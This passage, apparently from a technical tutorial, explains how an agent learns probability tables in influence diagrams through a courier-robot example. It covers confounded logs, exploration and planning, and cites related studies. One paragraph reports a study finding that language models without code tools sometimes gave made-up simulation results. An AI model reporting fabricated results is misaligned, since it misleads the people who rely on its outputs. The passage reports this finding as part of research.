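The state of the corridor is a confounder, an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome. A longer log would only make the agent more certain of the wrong estimate. If the agent adds its own trips to the logged counts, it needs about 3,000 trips before its estimate for the short route falls below 0.7. By then it has lost about 1,200 units of utility.

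Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar delay in a simulation with two options. The better option succeeded 40% of the time and the other 30%, but their success rates in a confounded log were 0% and 37.5%. A learner that pooled 5,000 logged cases with its own experience took until the end of 10,000 trials to fully correct the error. A learner that ignored the log soon found the better option.

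### Recording, adjusting and randomizing

The simplest remedy is to record everything that the choice depended on. Schulte and Poupart show that once the agent conditions on all the causes of an action, the conditional probability of an outcome equals the probability that the action would produce it. They argue that an agent learning from its own actions meets this condition automatically, because it knows why it acted. The condition may not hold when the agent learns from a log made by someone who had more information. For example, a hockey player knows about their own injury when deciding whether to shoot, but a coach who studies the results may not.

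An agent's own records can also be confounded if they leave out the reasons for its choices. If the courier follows its best policy and logs the route but not the reading, its short trips have an on-time rate of 0.81, because it takes the short route only after a "quiet" reading. If it took the short route on every trip, the rate would be 0.66.

If the log includes the confounder, the agent can adjust for it. It estimates the on-time rate in each state of the corridor and weights the results by how often each state occurs:

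$$P(\text{on time} \mid \text{set short}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{on time} \mid \text{short}, c) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

This is the same sum that the influence diagram uses. It works only if the log has cases of the action in every state, but the dispatcher never used the short route in a crowd. If the dispatcher had done so on one in ten crowded trips, 1,000 trips would include 40 such cases. The raw on-time rate for the short route would be 0.86 and the adjusted rate about 0.66. But with only 40 crowded cases, the adjusted value of the short route would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 units, nearly as large as the 0.4 difference between the routes.

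The agent should not adjust for something that the action changes. The robot's speed depends on its route, so comparing only trips at the same speed would hide part of the route's effect.

Randomizing works even if nobody knows what the confounders are. If a coin flip determines the route, the choice cannot depend on the crowd, and short trips have an on-time rate of 0.66. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives the standard medical example, in which doctors may prescribe a drug mainly to wealthier patients who would have recovered anyway. Random assignment removes that bias.

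Randomizing can lead to large losses, though. The robot would need about 1,100 trips by each route to separate on-time rates of 0.66 and 0.70 by two standard deviations, and it would lose about 430 units on the short-route trips. A later section covers ways to choose informative actions with smaller losses.

### Conditioning on the agent's inclination

Randomizing gives the average effect of an action, but the choice someone was about to make can be evidence about the confounder. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl show this with an imaginary casino that has two slot machines. Gamblers do not realise that their choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino knows this and sets the machines to pay less to people who play the machine they would naturally choose.

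| The gambler is about to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Machine 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time. When inspectors assign machines at random, both machines produce wins 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Neither kind of data gives a reason to prefer one machine, but a gambler who always does the opposite of what they were about to do wins 45% of the time.

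In an influence diagram, the inclination is a chance node that the agent observes before it decides. The table for winning has a column for each pair of inclination and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a log of gamblers who followed their inclinations can fill only the two columns where inclination and action match. The other two start with counts of 1 and 1, and the agent learns them by acting.

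Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl compared three learners over 1,000 rounds, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. They measured regret, here the winnings lost compared with a player who can see the hidden factors. A learner that ignored its inclination had an average regret of 150, about what it would lose by choosing at random. One that treated its inclination as an observation had a regret of 11. A third did the same but also started from the log and used it to favour the machine that looked better, and it had a regret of 0.9. In a second casino, where one machine looked better in the log and the other looked better under random assignment, the three learners had regrets of 84, 13 and 5.

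The courier robot can use the dispatcher in the same way if the dispatcher still works there. If the dispatcher names a route before each trip and the robot follows it, the log's rates of 0.9 and 0.7 are correct, and the robot earns 8.2, as much as if it could see the corridor in advance. This requires the dispatcher to choose routes as they did when they made the log.

The robot's inclination usually adds no information, because the robot calculates it from the reading and its tables. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that when no hidden factor affects both the choice and the outcome, conditioning on the inclination cannot improve the best policy. Conditioning on it could help if a component with unrecorded inputs influenced the choice, such as a camera module that steers the robot away from people without logging what it detects.

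*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) notes that overruling the inclination of a patient or a doctor is often impossible or unethical. It instead uses records of whether patients followed their assigned treatment, because these also give partial evidence about hidden differences between patients.

### Combining a log with the agent's own cases

If the log has no hidden confounders, the agent can add the logged cases to its own counts. Cooper and Yoo tested this kind of mixture with data from a network that models problems during anaesthesia. With 50 experimental cases, the average error in predicting the effect of setting a variable was 0.056. Adding 100 observed cases reduced it to 0.029, and adding 300 reduced it to 0.015, slightly better than 500 experimental cases alone. They used only pairs of variables without a common cause, so the results do not apply to a log like the dispatcher's.

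An agent that keeps its own counts separate from the logged ones can check whether they agree. After about 14 of its own short trips, the robot's evidence would typically favour an on-time rate of 0.66 over the log's 0.9 by 20 to 1. If it had already merged its trips with 600 logged ones, the combined on-time rate would barely differ from the log's.

If the robot knows the dispatcher's rule, it does not have to throw the log away. Every logged short trip must have had a clear corridor and every long trip a crowded one, so the robot can put each case in the right column:

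- The corridor table gets 400 counts for "crowded" and 600 for "clear".
- The "short, clear" column of the arrival table gets 540 on-time and 60 late arrivals.
- The "long" column gets 280 on-time and 120 late arrivals.
- The "short, crowded" column gets nothing and keeps its prior counts.

If those prior counts are 1 and 1, the robot estimates that the short route is worth 7.4 and takes it. It switches to the long route when its estimate for the "short, crowded" column falls below 0.4. If arrivals occur at their average rate, the switch takes about three trips through a crowd, or seven or eight trips in total, and the robot loses about 3 units. With the pooled counts and the same log, the robot needed 3,000 trips to switch and lost 1,200 units.

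If the rule is unknown, the agent can try to learn it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, 2021) fits one model with a hidden variable to both kinds of data, then uses it to work out the effects of the learner's own actions. For the courier, the corridor and arrival tables would be the same for all trips, but the logged trips would have an extra arc from the corridor to the route and a table for the dispatcher's choices. The robot could then use expectation-maximization on the log and its own cases together.

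Even without such a model, the log limits what the effect of an action could be. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee use bounds that hold for any confounder:

$$P(y \mid x)\,P(x) \;\le\; P(y \mid \text{set } x) \;\le\; P(y \mid x)\,P(x) + 1 - P(x)$$

Of all the logged trips, 54% took the short route and arrived on time. On the 40% where the dispatcher chose the long route, the short route might have been late every time or on time every time. Its true on-time rate is therefore between 54% and 94%. For the long route, the same calculation gives 28% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the log alone is not enough to tell which route is better.

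They use these bounds to limit the optimistic estimates of a learner that tries whichever option could still plausibly be best. In one simulation, the better option succeeded 40% of the time and the log gave an upper bound of 30% for the other, so the learner found the better one almost immediately. When the upper bound was 50%, the log neither helped nor harmed the learner. Pooling the cases directly gave the worst results in both simulations.

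Using a biased log can still be better than ignoring it if the bias is small. In experiments with artificially biased logs, *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) found that using the log gave the lowest regret when the bias was 0 or 0.3, but that learning without it was better when the logged estimates were more misleading. Regret was lowest with no hidden confounders but did not rise steadily as more were hidden, so the number of unrecorded variables is a poor guide to how far to trust a log.

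### Intended and executed actions

Suppose the robot has a safety controller that turns it back whenever it finds the corridor crowded, and that the detour to the long route takes no extra time. If the planner orders the short route on every trip, the robot is on time on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82% of trips. As in the earlier example of the locked door, all of these trips appear as short ones in a log that contains only the orders.

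The rate of 0.82 is correct for ordering the short route while the controller is working, but the rate for travelling the short route is 0.66. If the owner replaces the controller with one that never turns back, the robot will keep ordering the short route and earn 6.6 instead of 8.2.

The arrival table therefore needs the executed route. But that is not enough here, because the robot completed the short route only when the corridor was clear, so the log would again give a rate of 0.9. The robot also has to record the corridor's state whenever the controller turns it back. For the locked door, the executed route is enough as long as the locking is unrelated to the crowd.

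Cooper and Yoo also make the intended setting a parent of the actual one. Their example is a patient in a trial who does not take the assigned drug. The agent learns from the cases how often the actual setting matches the intended one, and may find that the intention has little effect.

### Learning effects from predictions about past decisions

Sometimes an agent sees only the output of a model that someone else trained on the log. Suppose a model trained on the dispatcher's trips predicts whether a parcel will arrive on time, without using the route as an input. It gives a probability of 0.82 for every trip, which is correct for trips the dispatcher managed. If the robot believes the dispatcher always used the short route, it will infer that the short route succeeds 82% of the time, take it and earn 6.6. If it believes the dispatcher always used the long route, it will take the long route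 and earn 7.0, although its reasoning is wrong.

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a simulated doctor who uses Bayes' theorem correctly. The doctor sees a prediction of how long a patient will survive. The prediction comes from a model that was trained on 1,000 past patients but did not take their doses as an input. The doctor treats the prediction as evidence about the drug's effect, then chooses between a low and a high dose.

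When doctors were wrong only about how well the drug works, the prediction corrected the mistake and patients did better. When doctors were wrong only about the doses that past patients had received, the prediction could make their estimate of the drug's effect worse, and some of them chose worse doses than they would have without it. This happened even though the prediction model had the right form for the data and the doctors' reasoning was correct.

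Nyberg and colleagues recommend documenting how past patients were treated and training users to understand the data. They simulated only linear relationships and a single prediction, and the doctor could not learn from the results of the chosen dose. An agent that keeps acting can learn from its results, but only for the actions it takes.

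## Running learning and deliberation in one loop

An agent that learns from its own actions has to update its probability tables between decisions. The courier's five-step loop covers the simplest case. An agent that makes several linked decisions, or sees only part of its surroundings, also has to work out its current situation before it plans, and it needs a rule for when to solve the diagram again.

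### The order of operations

1. Filter: compute the probabilities of whatever the agent cannot see, using the latest readings and the tables as they stood before this case.
2. Plan: compute the expected utility of each action from the mean of every column, and choose the best.
3. Act, and note the action that the agent actually carried out.
4. Record what the agent observes afterwards.
5. Update the counts in the columns that the case belongs to, with fractions where the case leaves the column or state open.
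6. Solve the diagram again if the new means could change the policy.

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) uses almost the same order for agents that learn how their sensors behave and what their actions do. Active inference is a framework from neuroscience that gives each action a single score for both reaching preferred states and gaining information. The agents keep their counts from one episode to the next but start each episode with a fresh belief about where they are.

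Suppose the courier's column for the short route through a clear corridor has counts of 10 on-time and 2 late arrivals, and its other columns hold their true values. The sensor reads "quiet", so the corridor is crowded with probability 1/7. The short route is worth 7.57 and the long one 7.0. The robot takes the short route, finds the corridor clear and arrives late. The counts become 10 and 3, which lowers the short route's value to 7.02, still above 7.0, so the policy stays the same. A second such trip changes the counts to 10 and 4 and lowers the value to 6.55, so the robot switches to the long route.

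The agent has to update the table after filtering, because otherwise it uses the same evidence twice. Suppose the corridor table has counts of 0.8 for "crowded" and 1.2 for "clear", and the sensor reads "busy". The chance of a crowd is then 0.73. If the robot immediately adds 0.73 to the "crowded" count and 0.27 to the "clear" count, the table's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.51. Filtering the same reading again with the new table gives 0.81. With a sample size of 20 instead of 2, the second result would be 0.74, so the error is largest when the robot has little experience.

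Step 3 assumes that the agent knows what it did. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes agents that lack this knowledge and have to infer their sequence of actions from their observations. In two navigation tasks, these agents performed about as well as agents that knew their actions. But when the action has to be inferred, every case has one more missing observation.

### Updating after every step or at the end of an episode

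An agent that waits until the end of an episode can divide its counts more accurately. Suppose the courier's camera fails on a short trip after a "quiet" reading. If the robot updates the corridor table right after the reading, it adds 0.14 to the count for "crowded". If it waits and then arrives late, the delay raises the probability of a crowd to 0.54, so it adds 0.54 instead. Waldeck's agents update after each step using their current beliefs, so they never use later evidence to correct the division.

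An agent that waits until an episode ends to update its probability tables cannot learn from that episode while still in it. Sahin's *A Bayesian Network Approach to the Self-organization and Learning in Intelligent Agents* (2000) describes a simulated dog that updates its tables after every step. The dog uses an influence diagram to drive a sheep into a pen on a four-by-four grid. The diagram has chance nodes for the positions of the two animals and for the sheep's next move.

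In one run, the animals got stuck moving back and forth between the same squares. At one position, the dog initially expected the sheep to go left, toward the pen, with probability 0.8, but the sheep went right each time. Over five visits, that probability fell to 0.33. The expected utility of following the sheep fell with it, from 0.45 to 0.332, just under the 0.333 for standing still. The dog then stood still, and the sheep went left and soon entered the pen. When Sahin switched learning off, the animals repeated the same moves until the simulation reached its step limit. An agent that updated only between episodes would have been stuck for just as long.

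How quickly the dog changed its action depended on the weight of its old evidence. Sahin describes the update as plain counting, but the probabilities in the loop shrink by about a fifth at each visit, as fading with q = 0.8 would produce. The dog changed its action after four surprises, but would have needed about seven if it had started with four cases out of five and counted normally. In another run, the dog had no cases for the situation and gave each of the sheep's five possible moves a probability of 0.2. After seeing one move, it gave that move a probability of 1, because the method has no prior counts. These single runs were chosen to illustrate how the loop works, so they don't show how often it helps.

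An agent can combine the two schedules. During an episode, it makes provisional updates and plans with them. Once everything is known, it restores the counts from the start of the episode and adds the cases, now divided more accurately.

Updating can also be much less frequent. Umez-Eronini and Sahin (2007), in *Decision Theoretic Agent Design for Personal Rapid Transit Systems*, simulated two driverless vehicles that share single-lane tracks and decide when to move, stop or take a detour. Each vehicle updated its tables every 500 steps. The longer test ran for 36,000 steps:

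| Vehicle's decision method | Trips completed | Mean steps per trip | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 558 | 132 | 0.03 |
| Influence diagram, no learning | 647 | 112 | 0.15 |
| Influence diagram, learning its tables | 623 | 116 | 0.13 |
| Influence diagram, learning its tables and utilities | 671 | 108 | 0.13 |

Learning the tables made trips slightly slower and collisions slightly rarer. The test cannot show whether more frequent updates would have helped. Umez-Eronini and Sahin blame the collisions on the design of the diagram, which updating the tables would not have changed.

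### When to solve the diagram again

Solving the courier's diagram takes only a few multiplications, so the robot can do it after every trip. But in a larger problem, an agent that chooses among four moves at each of eight steps has 65,536 action sequences to compare. Waldeck's method avoids listing them by passing messages forward and backward along the planned steps for up to 100 rounds, and it repeats the whole calculation after each real step.

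An agent can skip some of this work, because a single case hardly changes a well-established column. If the column has sample size s, one case changes its mean by at most 1/(s + 1). If each of the courier's arrival columns contains 100 cases and the corridor and sensor tables are settled, one trip changes either route's expected utility by at most about 0.1. After "quiet", the short route leads by 1.14, so the robot can keep its policy for at least ten more trips without solving the diagram again. When the lead is only 0.02, as in the worked example above, the robot should solve the diagram after every trip. An agent that fades its counts needs to check more often because its sample sizes stay small.

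### When average probabilities are enough

As shown earlier, the courier needs only the mean of each column to plan a single trip. Planning with means stops being exact when the probability of an outcome depends on the same uncertain number twice, which is common in longer plans. In models like the one in *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, the tables are the same at every time step, so a plan that repeats an action in the same situation uses the same column again.

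Take a column with counts of 1 and 1, so the mean chance of success is 1/2. An average table gives two successes in a row a probability of 1/4. But after one success the counts would be 2 and 1, and the chance of a second success would be 2/3:

$$P(\text{two successes}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad E[\theta^2] = m^2 + v = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The average table leaves out the variance v. Over two trials, the probability is 1/3 for two successes, 1/3 for two failures, and 1/3 for one of each. The trials would be independent if the agent knew the true probability, but it doesn't, so each result is evidence about the next.

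The same thing can happen within one episode if two nodes share a table. If the courier had two sensors of the same untested model, multiplying their average reliabilities would be wrong, because the accuracy of one is evidence about the accuracy of the other.

The error matters when the utility depends on the outcomes jointly. If the owner instead pays 10 for each punctual parcel, two trips with a mean of 1/2 are worth 10 in total under either calculation. For a case where it matters, suppose the corridor is certain to be clear on Sundays, and the robot has counts of 2 and 1 for the short route through it. It knows the long route's probability of 0.7 almost exactly. It must deliver two halves of a machine on separate trips, and they are worth 20 if both arrive on time and nothing otherwise.

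| Route for both trips | Value with average tables | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Long | 9.8 | 9.8 |

With average tables, the robot takes the long route. The short route is better under the exact calculation, because it might be very good, and that possibility makes two successes more likely than the square of its average success probability.

To evaluate a fixed plan like this one without deriving a formula, a program can draw a complete set of tables from the Dirichlet distributions, compute the plan's value with those tables, and average over many draws. Both trips have to use the same table within each draw, because drawing a new one for each trip would give the average-table answer again.

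### Planning that includes future learning

Planning with average tables also ignores how the agent could use the results of its first actions to choose later ones. Suppose the robot has the same counts as before and three separate Sunday parcels to deliver, each worth 10 if it arrives on time. The short route's mean is 0.67, so with average tables the robot takes the long route all three times, for an expected utility of 21.0.

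Bayes-adaptive planning updates a temporary copy of the counts along every branch of the plan:

1. The first trip by the short route is worth 6.67.
2. If it is on time, which has probability 2/3, the counts become 3 and 1. The robot goes short again and expects 7.5. On the last trip it goes short if the second was on time, for 8.0, and long if it was not, for 7.0. The two remaining trips are worth 15.25.
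3. If the first trip is late, the counts become 2 and 2. The robot takes the long route twice, for 14.0.

The total is 6.67 + 2/3 × 15.25 + 1/3 × 14.0 = 21.5. The robot gains half a unit by starting with the route that looks worse, because it can switch routes after seeing the result. This calculation is exact, given the prior, but it grows very quickly with the number of trips. An ordinary courier trip has 12 possible cases, depending on the reading, the route, the corridor and the arrival, so a ten-trip plan would have about 62 billion possible histories. Many of them lead to the same counts, which saves some work, but the number of distinct sets of counts also grows with every column and every trip.

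Waldeck freezes the tables instead. Every step of the plan gets its own copy of each table with the current counts, and an imagined outcome at one step does not affect any other step. Planning then takes about as much computation as it would with known tables. A planner with frozen tables would otherwise never choose an action for what it might learn, so Waldeck's score includes a term for the information each step is expected to provide.

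The drawback is that this term does not shrink along the plan. For a column with counts of 1 and 1, the first observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about the column's true probability by 0.193 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A second would add only 0.137 and a third 0.106, but a frozen plan counts 0.193 every time. If the plan uses the column eight times, the expected total comes to 1.55 nats instead of the correct 0.77.

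Waldeck's agents carry out only the first action of each plan and then plan again with the real counts, so the overestimate never extends beyond one plan, though it can still affect which first action looks best. Waldeck also describes a compromise that adds the expected fractions of a count to the temporary tables at each step. In the example, the counts become 1.5 and 1.5 after one imagined step, and the expected information from the second observation is 0.140, close to the exact 0.137. However, the mean stays at 1/2, so the compromise still gives two successes in a row a probability of 1/4. In Waldeck's grid-world tests, described in the next section, the agent found the safe route even with frozen tables.

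### Keeping imagined outcomes out of the counts

A planner that simulates the future produces cases that look exactly like real ones, but the agent must never add them to its stored counts. They come from its own tables, so they contain no new evidence.

Suppose the courier starts with counts of 10 and 2 for the short route through a clear corridor, simulates 1,000 trips with all outcomes drawn from the original table, and adds the results to its counts. Its estimate stays near 0.83, but its sample size rises to 1,012. If the slow automatic door then lowers the true chance of a punctual arrival to 0.6, the courier needs about 400 real cases to correct its policy instead of about 5.

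It is worse if the robot updates the table after each simulated trip and draws the next outcome from the updated table. Early chance results then make similar ones more likely, and the estimate settles at a random value that follows the Dirichlet distribution describing the robot's initial uncertainty. The robot therefore has about a 23% chance of ending below the limit of 0.767 and abandoning a good route, with a sample size of more than 1,000 that makes the wrong estimate look reliable.

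Waldeck gives each step its own copy of the table partly to keep imagined counts from outnumbering real ones. If the steps shared one table, each round of the planning calculation would add roughly one imagined count per step to it. With eight steps and 100 rounds, that could mean 800 imagined counts for every real action.

The simplest protection is to let the planner work on a copy and discard the copy after each decision. A log that mixes simulated and real cases should record each case's source. Cases from an outside simulator, discussed earlier, can still supply prior counts with a limited sample size, because the simulator's designers may have put knowledge into it that the agent lacks.

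Umez-Eronini and Sahin deliberately mixed generated cases into their updates. At each update they combined 100 cases drawn from the vehicle's existing network with 100 recent observations. This does no lasting harm, because the new tables replace the old ones and the generated cases stand in for the old counts. The effect is similar to shrinking the old evidence to 100 cases before adding new ones. Fading the stored counts serves the same purpose without the noise that sampling adds. If only ten of the generated cases fall in a column with a true mean of 0.9, their proportion has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

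### Charging a failure to the right decision

When one decision leads to another, either could cause a bad result. Suppose that when the courier meets a crowd, it can either wait, which gives it a 0.3 probability of arriving on time, or sound its horn, which raises the probability to 0.6. Without the sensor, the short route is worth 6.6 if the courier always waits in a crowd and 7.8 if it always sounds its horn. The long route is worth 7.0.

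A robot that is still learning might use the horn on only one crowded trip in five. Its short trips are then on time at a rate of 0.684. If it keeps a single success rate for "short", it attributes the late arrivals to the route, when they were due to waiting. It will then conclude that the long route is better and stop going into the corridor before it has learned that the horn works.

An influence diagram that includes both decisions avoids this. The arrival table has separate columns for waiting and for the horn, so a late arrival after waiting counts only against waiting. The solver works backwards and values the short route by assuming that the robot will make the better choice in the crowd, so the upper decision needs no success rate of its own. The drawback is that the agent has more columns to fill.

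Belief-desire-intention agents, which choose from a library of ready-made plans, often can't use this solution. A plan may set several subgoals, each with its own alternative plans, so there are soon too many combinations to list. *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics* (Singh, Sardina and colleagues, 2011) adds learning to these agents' choice of plan. In a 2010 framework, each plan had a decision tree that estimated its chance of success in the current situation, and the agent picked plans at random, favoring those with higher estimates.

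The 2010 experiments compared two rules for recording failures. The aggressive rule counts a failure against every active plan in the hierarchy. The cautious rule counts it against a higher plan only after the agent has tried the choices below that plan often enough for their estimates to settle. For the courier, the aggressive rule would count every late arrival against "short", while the cautious rule would do so only after the robot had tested both waiting and the horn. The cautious rule keeps good plans from being penalized for bad choices below them, but it wastes time on plans that cannot work whatever the agent chooses. Each rule did better on some plan hierarchies.

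The group's preferred solution was a confidence measure in the rule for choosing plans. If p is a plan's estimated chance of success and c is the share of the ways to carry it out that the agent has tried in this situation, the plan's weight is

$$0.5 + c\,(p - 0.5)$$

A robot that has always waited in a crowd and always been late would have p = 0 for entering a crowded corridor, but it has tried only one of two methods, so c = 0.5 and the weight is 0.25. It will enter less often, but still sometimes. Once it has tried both methods, c is 1 and the weight equals the estimate p.

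A measure of how much the agent has tried can only rise, so an agent that relies on it will eventually trust its estimates completely, and will keep trusting them even if the world changes. In 2011, Singh and colleagues replaced it with a measure that adjusts how much the agent relies on learning as it runs, so the agent can in principle begin learning again any number of times. They also designed the measure to scale to larger plan libraries and demonstrated it in a controller for energy management.

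### Language models that revise probabilities from text

An agent built on a language model can keep a written history of its observations instead of stored counts, and ask the model for the current probabilities whenever it needs them. The courier's counts stay at 12 numbers, while its written history grows with every trip. The order of the cases can also affect the probabilities, which doesn't happen with unfaded counts. Filbry, Melo and Gal cite earlier studies in which language models weighted evidence differently depending on its position in the text.

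Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared language models' stated probabilities with the exact result of Bayes' theorem. In their "ProteinWorld", the model had to identify one of eight invented protein classes by choosing among six experiments. Its instructions contained the prior and every probability it needed. They also tested models on twenty questions, with 40 animals as targets. No outside source gives exact probabilities for this game, so they checked whether the model's updates agreed with its own judgement of how well each answer fitted each animal.

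| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Either test, no reasoning before the answer | Large errors after a few observations; at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an agent with exact updating |
| Twenty questions, with reasoning | Much smaller errors; the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions |
| Simple ProteinWorld, with reasoning | Almost no error; the best model did as well as the exact agent |
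| Hard ProteinWorld, with reasoning only | Large errors |
| Hard ProteinWorld, with reasoning and Python | Almost no error |

In ProteinWorld, the newer models without reasoning often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. An error like that can change a decision. After a "quiet" reading, the exact chance of a crowd is 0.14. If a model estimated it at 0.4, it would still correctly predict that the corridor was probably clear, but the courier would take the long route because 0.4 is above the limit of one third.

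With reasoning, the models set up Bayes' theorem correctly, and most of their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic. They also used thousands of unnecessary tokens rechecking correct answers. The courier's update is a single addition, so using a model for it would only make it slower and less reliable.

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the exact probabilities have no simple formula and have to come from simulation. Without Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run a simulation, and models in this situation sometimes reported made-up results. An agent whose memory is its own text could later mistake such results for observations, which is the same error as adding imagined outcomes to the counts. With Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent.

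Filbry and colleagues also asked models about future events and checked their probabilities for three kinds of contradiction: probabilities of all the possible outcomes that did not add up to one, a narrower event with a higher probability than a broader one that included it, and different probabilities for the same event described in two ways. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the answers were contradictory for almost every combination of model and kind of contradiction. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model.

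This matters for an agent that runs for weeks, since its history will not stay in one conversation. Filbry and colleagues conclude that strict outside control of a model's updates may no longer be necessary, but they still recommend an explicit record of the agent's current beliefs, to keep them consistent between conversations and let people inspect them. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer arithmetic errors but would still need some record to keep their beliefs from one conversation to the next.

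An agent with an influence diagram already has that record. The language model can do what counting cannot, such as reading a caretaker's message that the corridor "was packed this morning" and deciding that it means "crowded". Ordinary code can then add the case to the table and compute the expected utilities. This guarantees that the stored probabilities determine the action. An agent that states its probabilities in text and then chooses in text might not act on them, and a later section explains how to test whether it does.

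## Choosing actions for what they teach

Suppose the courier knows its corridor and sensor tables, and knows that the long route succeeds with probability 0.7, but has flat counts of 1 and 1 in both columns for the short route. Whatever the sensor reads, the courier then estimates that the short route is worth 5 and the long route 7. It therefore takes the long route on every trip and never collects data that could correct its estimates for the short one. This loses 0.64 units per trip, or 640 over 1,000 deliveries.

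To get out, the robot has to take the short route at some point, even though it expects to do worse that way. Choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome is called exploration.

### The trap of greedy choice

A greedy agent, which always takes the action that looks best, can go wrong even without flat counts. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example, in which an agent tries each of two options once, and the better one fails while the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then 0, and the worse option's average can never fall that low, so the agent never goes back. If the courier started with one clear trip by the short route and one trip by the long route, this would happen with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. More trials at the start reduce the risk but do not remove it.

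*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) traces such failures to decoys. A decoy is an inferior option that looks best under a wrong description of the world that still correctly predicts that option's results. The long route is a decoy because it looks best under the false belief that the short route succeeds half the time, and that belief correctly predicts everything the robot sees on the long route.

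Greedy choice works in some settings. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found that it can beat methods that explore when there are many options and several are nearly as good as the best, since the agent soon settles on one of them. The courier has only two routes, so it does not have this advantage. Circumstances can also force an agent to try an action it would not have chosen. If a broken lift closed the long route on one trip in 50, the courier would have enough good results from the short route to change its policy after nearly 300 trips.

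### Why a forward-looking agent can also stop too soon

Economists met the same problem in pricing. A shop that charges one price sees how many people buy at that price but learns little about demand at others. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated each price as a slot machine with unknown odds and asked whether a seller who experiments optimally must eventually learn the true demand. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise his answer as generally no. Experiments cost money, so the seller may rightly stop experimenting while still holding a wrong belief about demand.

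The courier's Sunday trips, when the corridor is always clear, show how this happens. Suppose the robot has 30 Sunday parcels to deliver, each worth 10 units if it arrives on time, and flat counts for the short route. The first trial is worth making. With probability 0.1 the robot arrives late, and its counts become 1 on time and 2 late. A second trial would then yield 3.67 fewer units in expectation than taking the long route. Even if that trial revealed the short route's true probability exactly, the expected gain would be only 0.09 units on each of the 28 remaining trips, or 2.5 in total. The robot therefore goes back to the long route for good. At least one such robot in ten ends up on the worse route this way, even though its reasoning is correct.

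Harrison and colleagues give an example of a price from which the seller learns nothing. A customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under one model of demand and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. At a price of 1, half of all customers buy under either model. A seller who gives the second model a probability of two thirds will calculate that 1 is the best price, charge it, and never change that belief, although the best price is 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second. The paper proposes a modified rule that avoids the uninformative price and keeps the seller's expected loss below a fixed amount however many customers arrive.

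Recent work strengthens the result for actions on a continuous scale. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) proves that a firm that maximises its immediate payoff will, with probability one, learn the wrong value for the return to its advertising. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, extend this to a firm that values what it learns. If the firm discounts the future at all, an optimal policy still leads to a wrong estimate for almost every true state of the world. Close to a settled belief, a small experiment barely reduces the firm's immediate payoff, but the firm also learns very little from it, and its experiments shrink away before it can tell the possible states apart.

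The proof covers a stable linear world where all evidence comes from the agent's own actions. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change the conclusion. Their result implies that an impatient agent cannot both follow its optimal policy and be sure of learning the truth. An owner who wants correct tables, perhaps because other robots will use them, therefore has to make the robot explore more than it would under its optimal policy.

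### Random trials and optimism

The simplest remedy is to take the worse-looking route at random on a small share of trips. If the courier does this on one trip in 20, and arrivals occur at their average rates, it needs about 110 trips to learn that the short route is better after "quiet", and loses about 70 units in the meantime. Because these trials are random, no hidden cause can influence both the choice and the outcome, as described earlier. But the trials continue after the courier has learned everything it needs, so it keeps losing 0.084 units per trip.

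The robot can make trials rarer over time. If the chance of a trial on trip t is 1/t, it makes seven or eight in the first 1,000 trips and two or three in the next 9,000. With so few later trials, it may miss a change. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent using this schedule may never discover something that can be observed only at ever longer intervals.

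Optimism leads the agent to try actions it knows little about. The robot plans with a value near the top of a column's plausible range instead of the column's mean. The 95th percentile of a flat column is 0.95, so the short route looks worth 9.5 and the robot takes it at once. The robot keeps taking that route if the results are good, but bad results lower the top of the range until it stops.

The range has to widen with time. On Sundays, a robot that always uses the 95th percentile permanently gives up the short route if its first two trips are late, because that percentile has then fallen to 0.63. This happens to one robot in a hundred. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that any fixed margin of optimism leaves some chance of permanent failure, and that pessimism does not help an agent explore. Standard methods therefore slowly raise an option's optimistic value while the agent is not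 choosing it.

Learning with a guarantee of this kind can lead to large losses. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives an optimistic algorithm with a formula for the width of the range. If the formula is applied to the courier's arrival table, with the long route known and a 5% allowance for error, the robot takes the short route after every reading for about 820 trips, until the range for a crowded corridor is narrow enough to rule out that route after "busy". The robot would lose about 850 units, more than the greedy robot loses in 1,300 trips.

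### Posterior sampling

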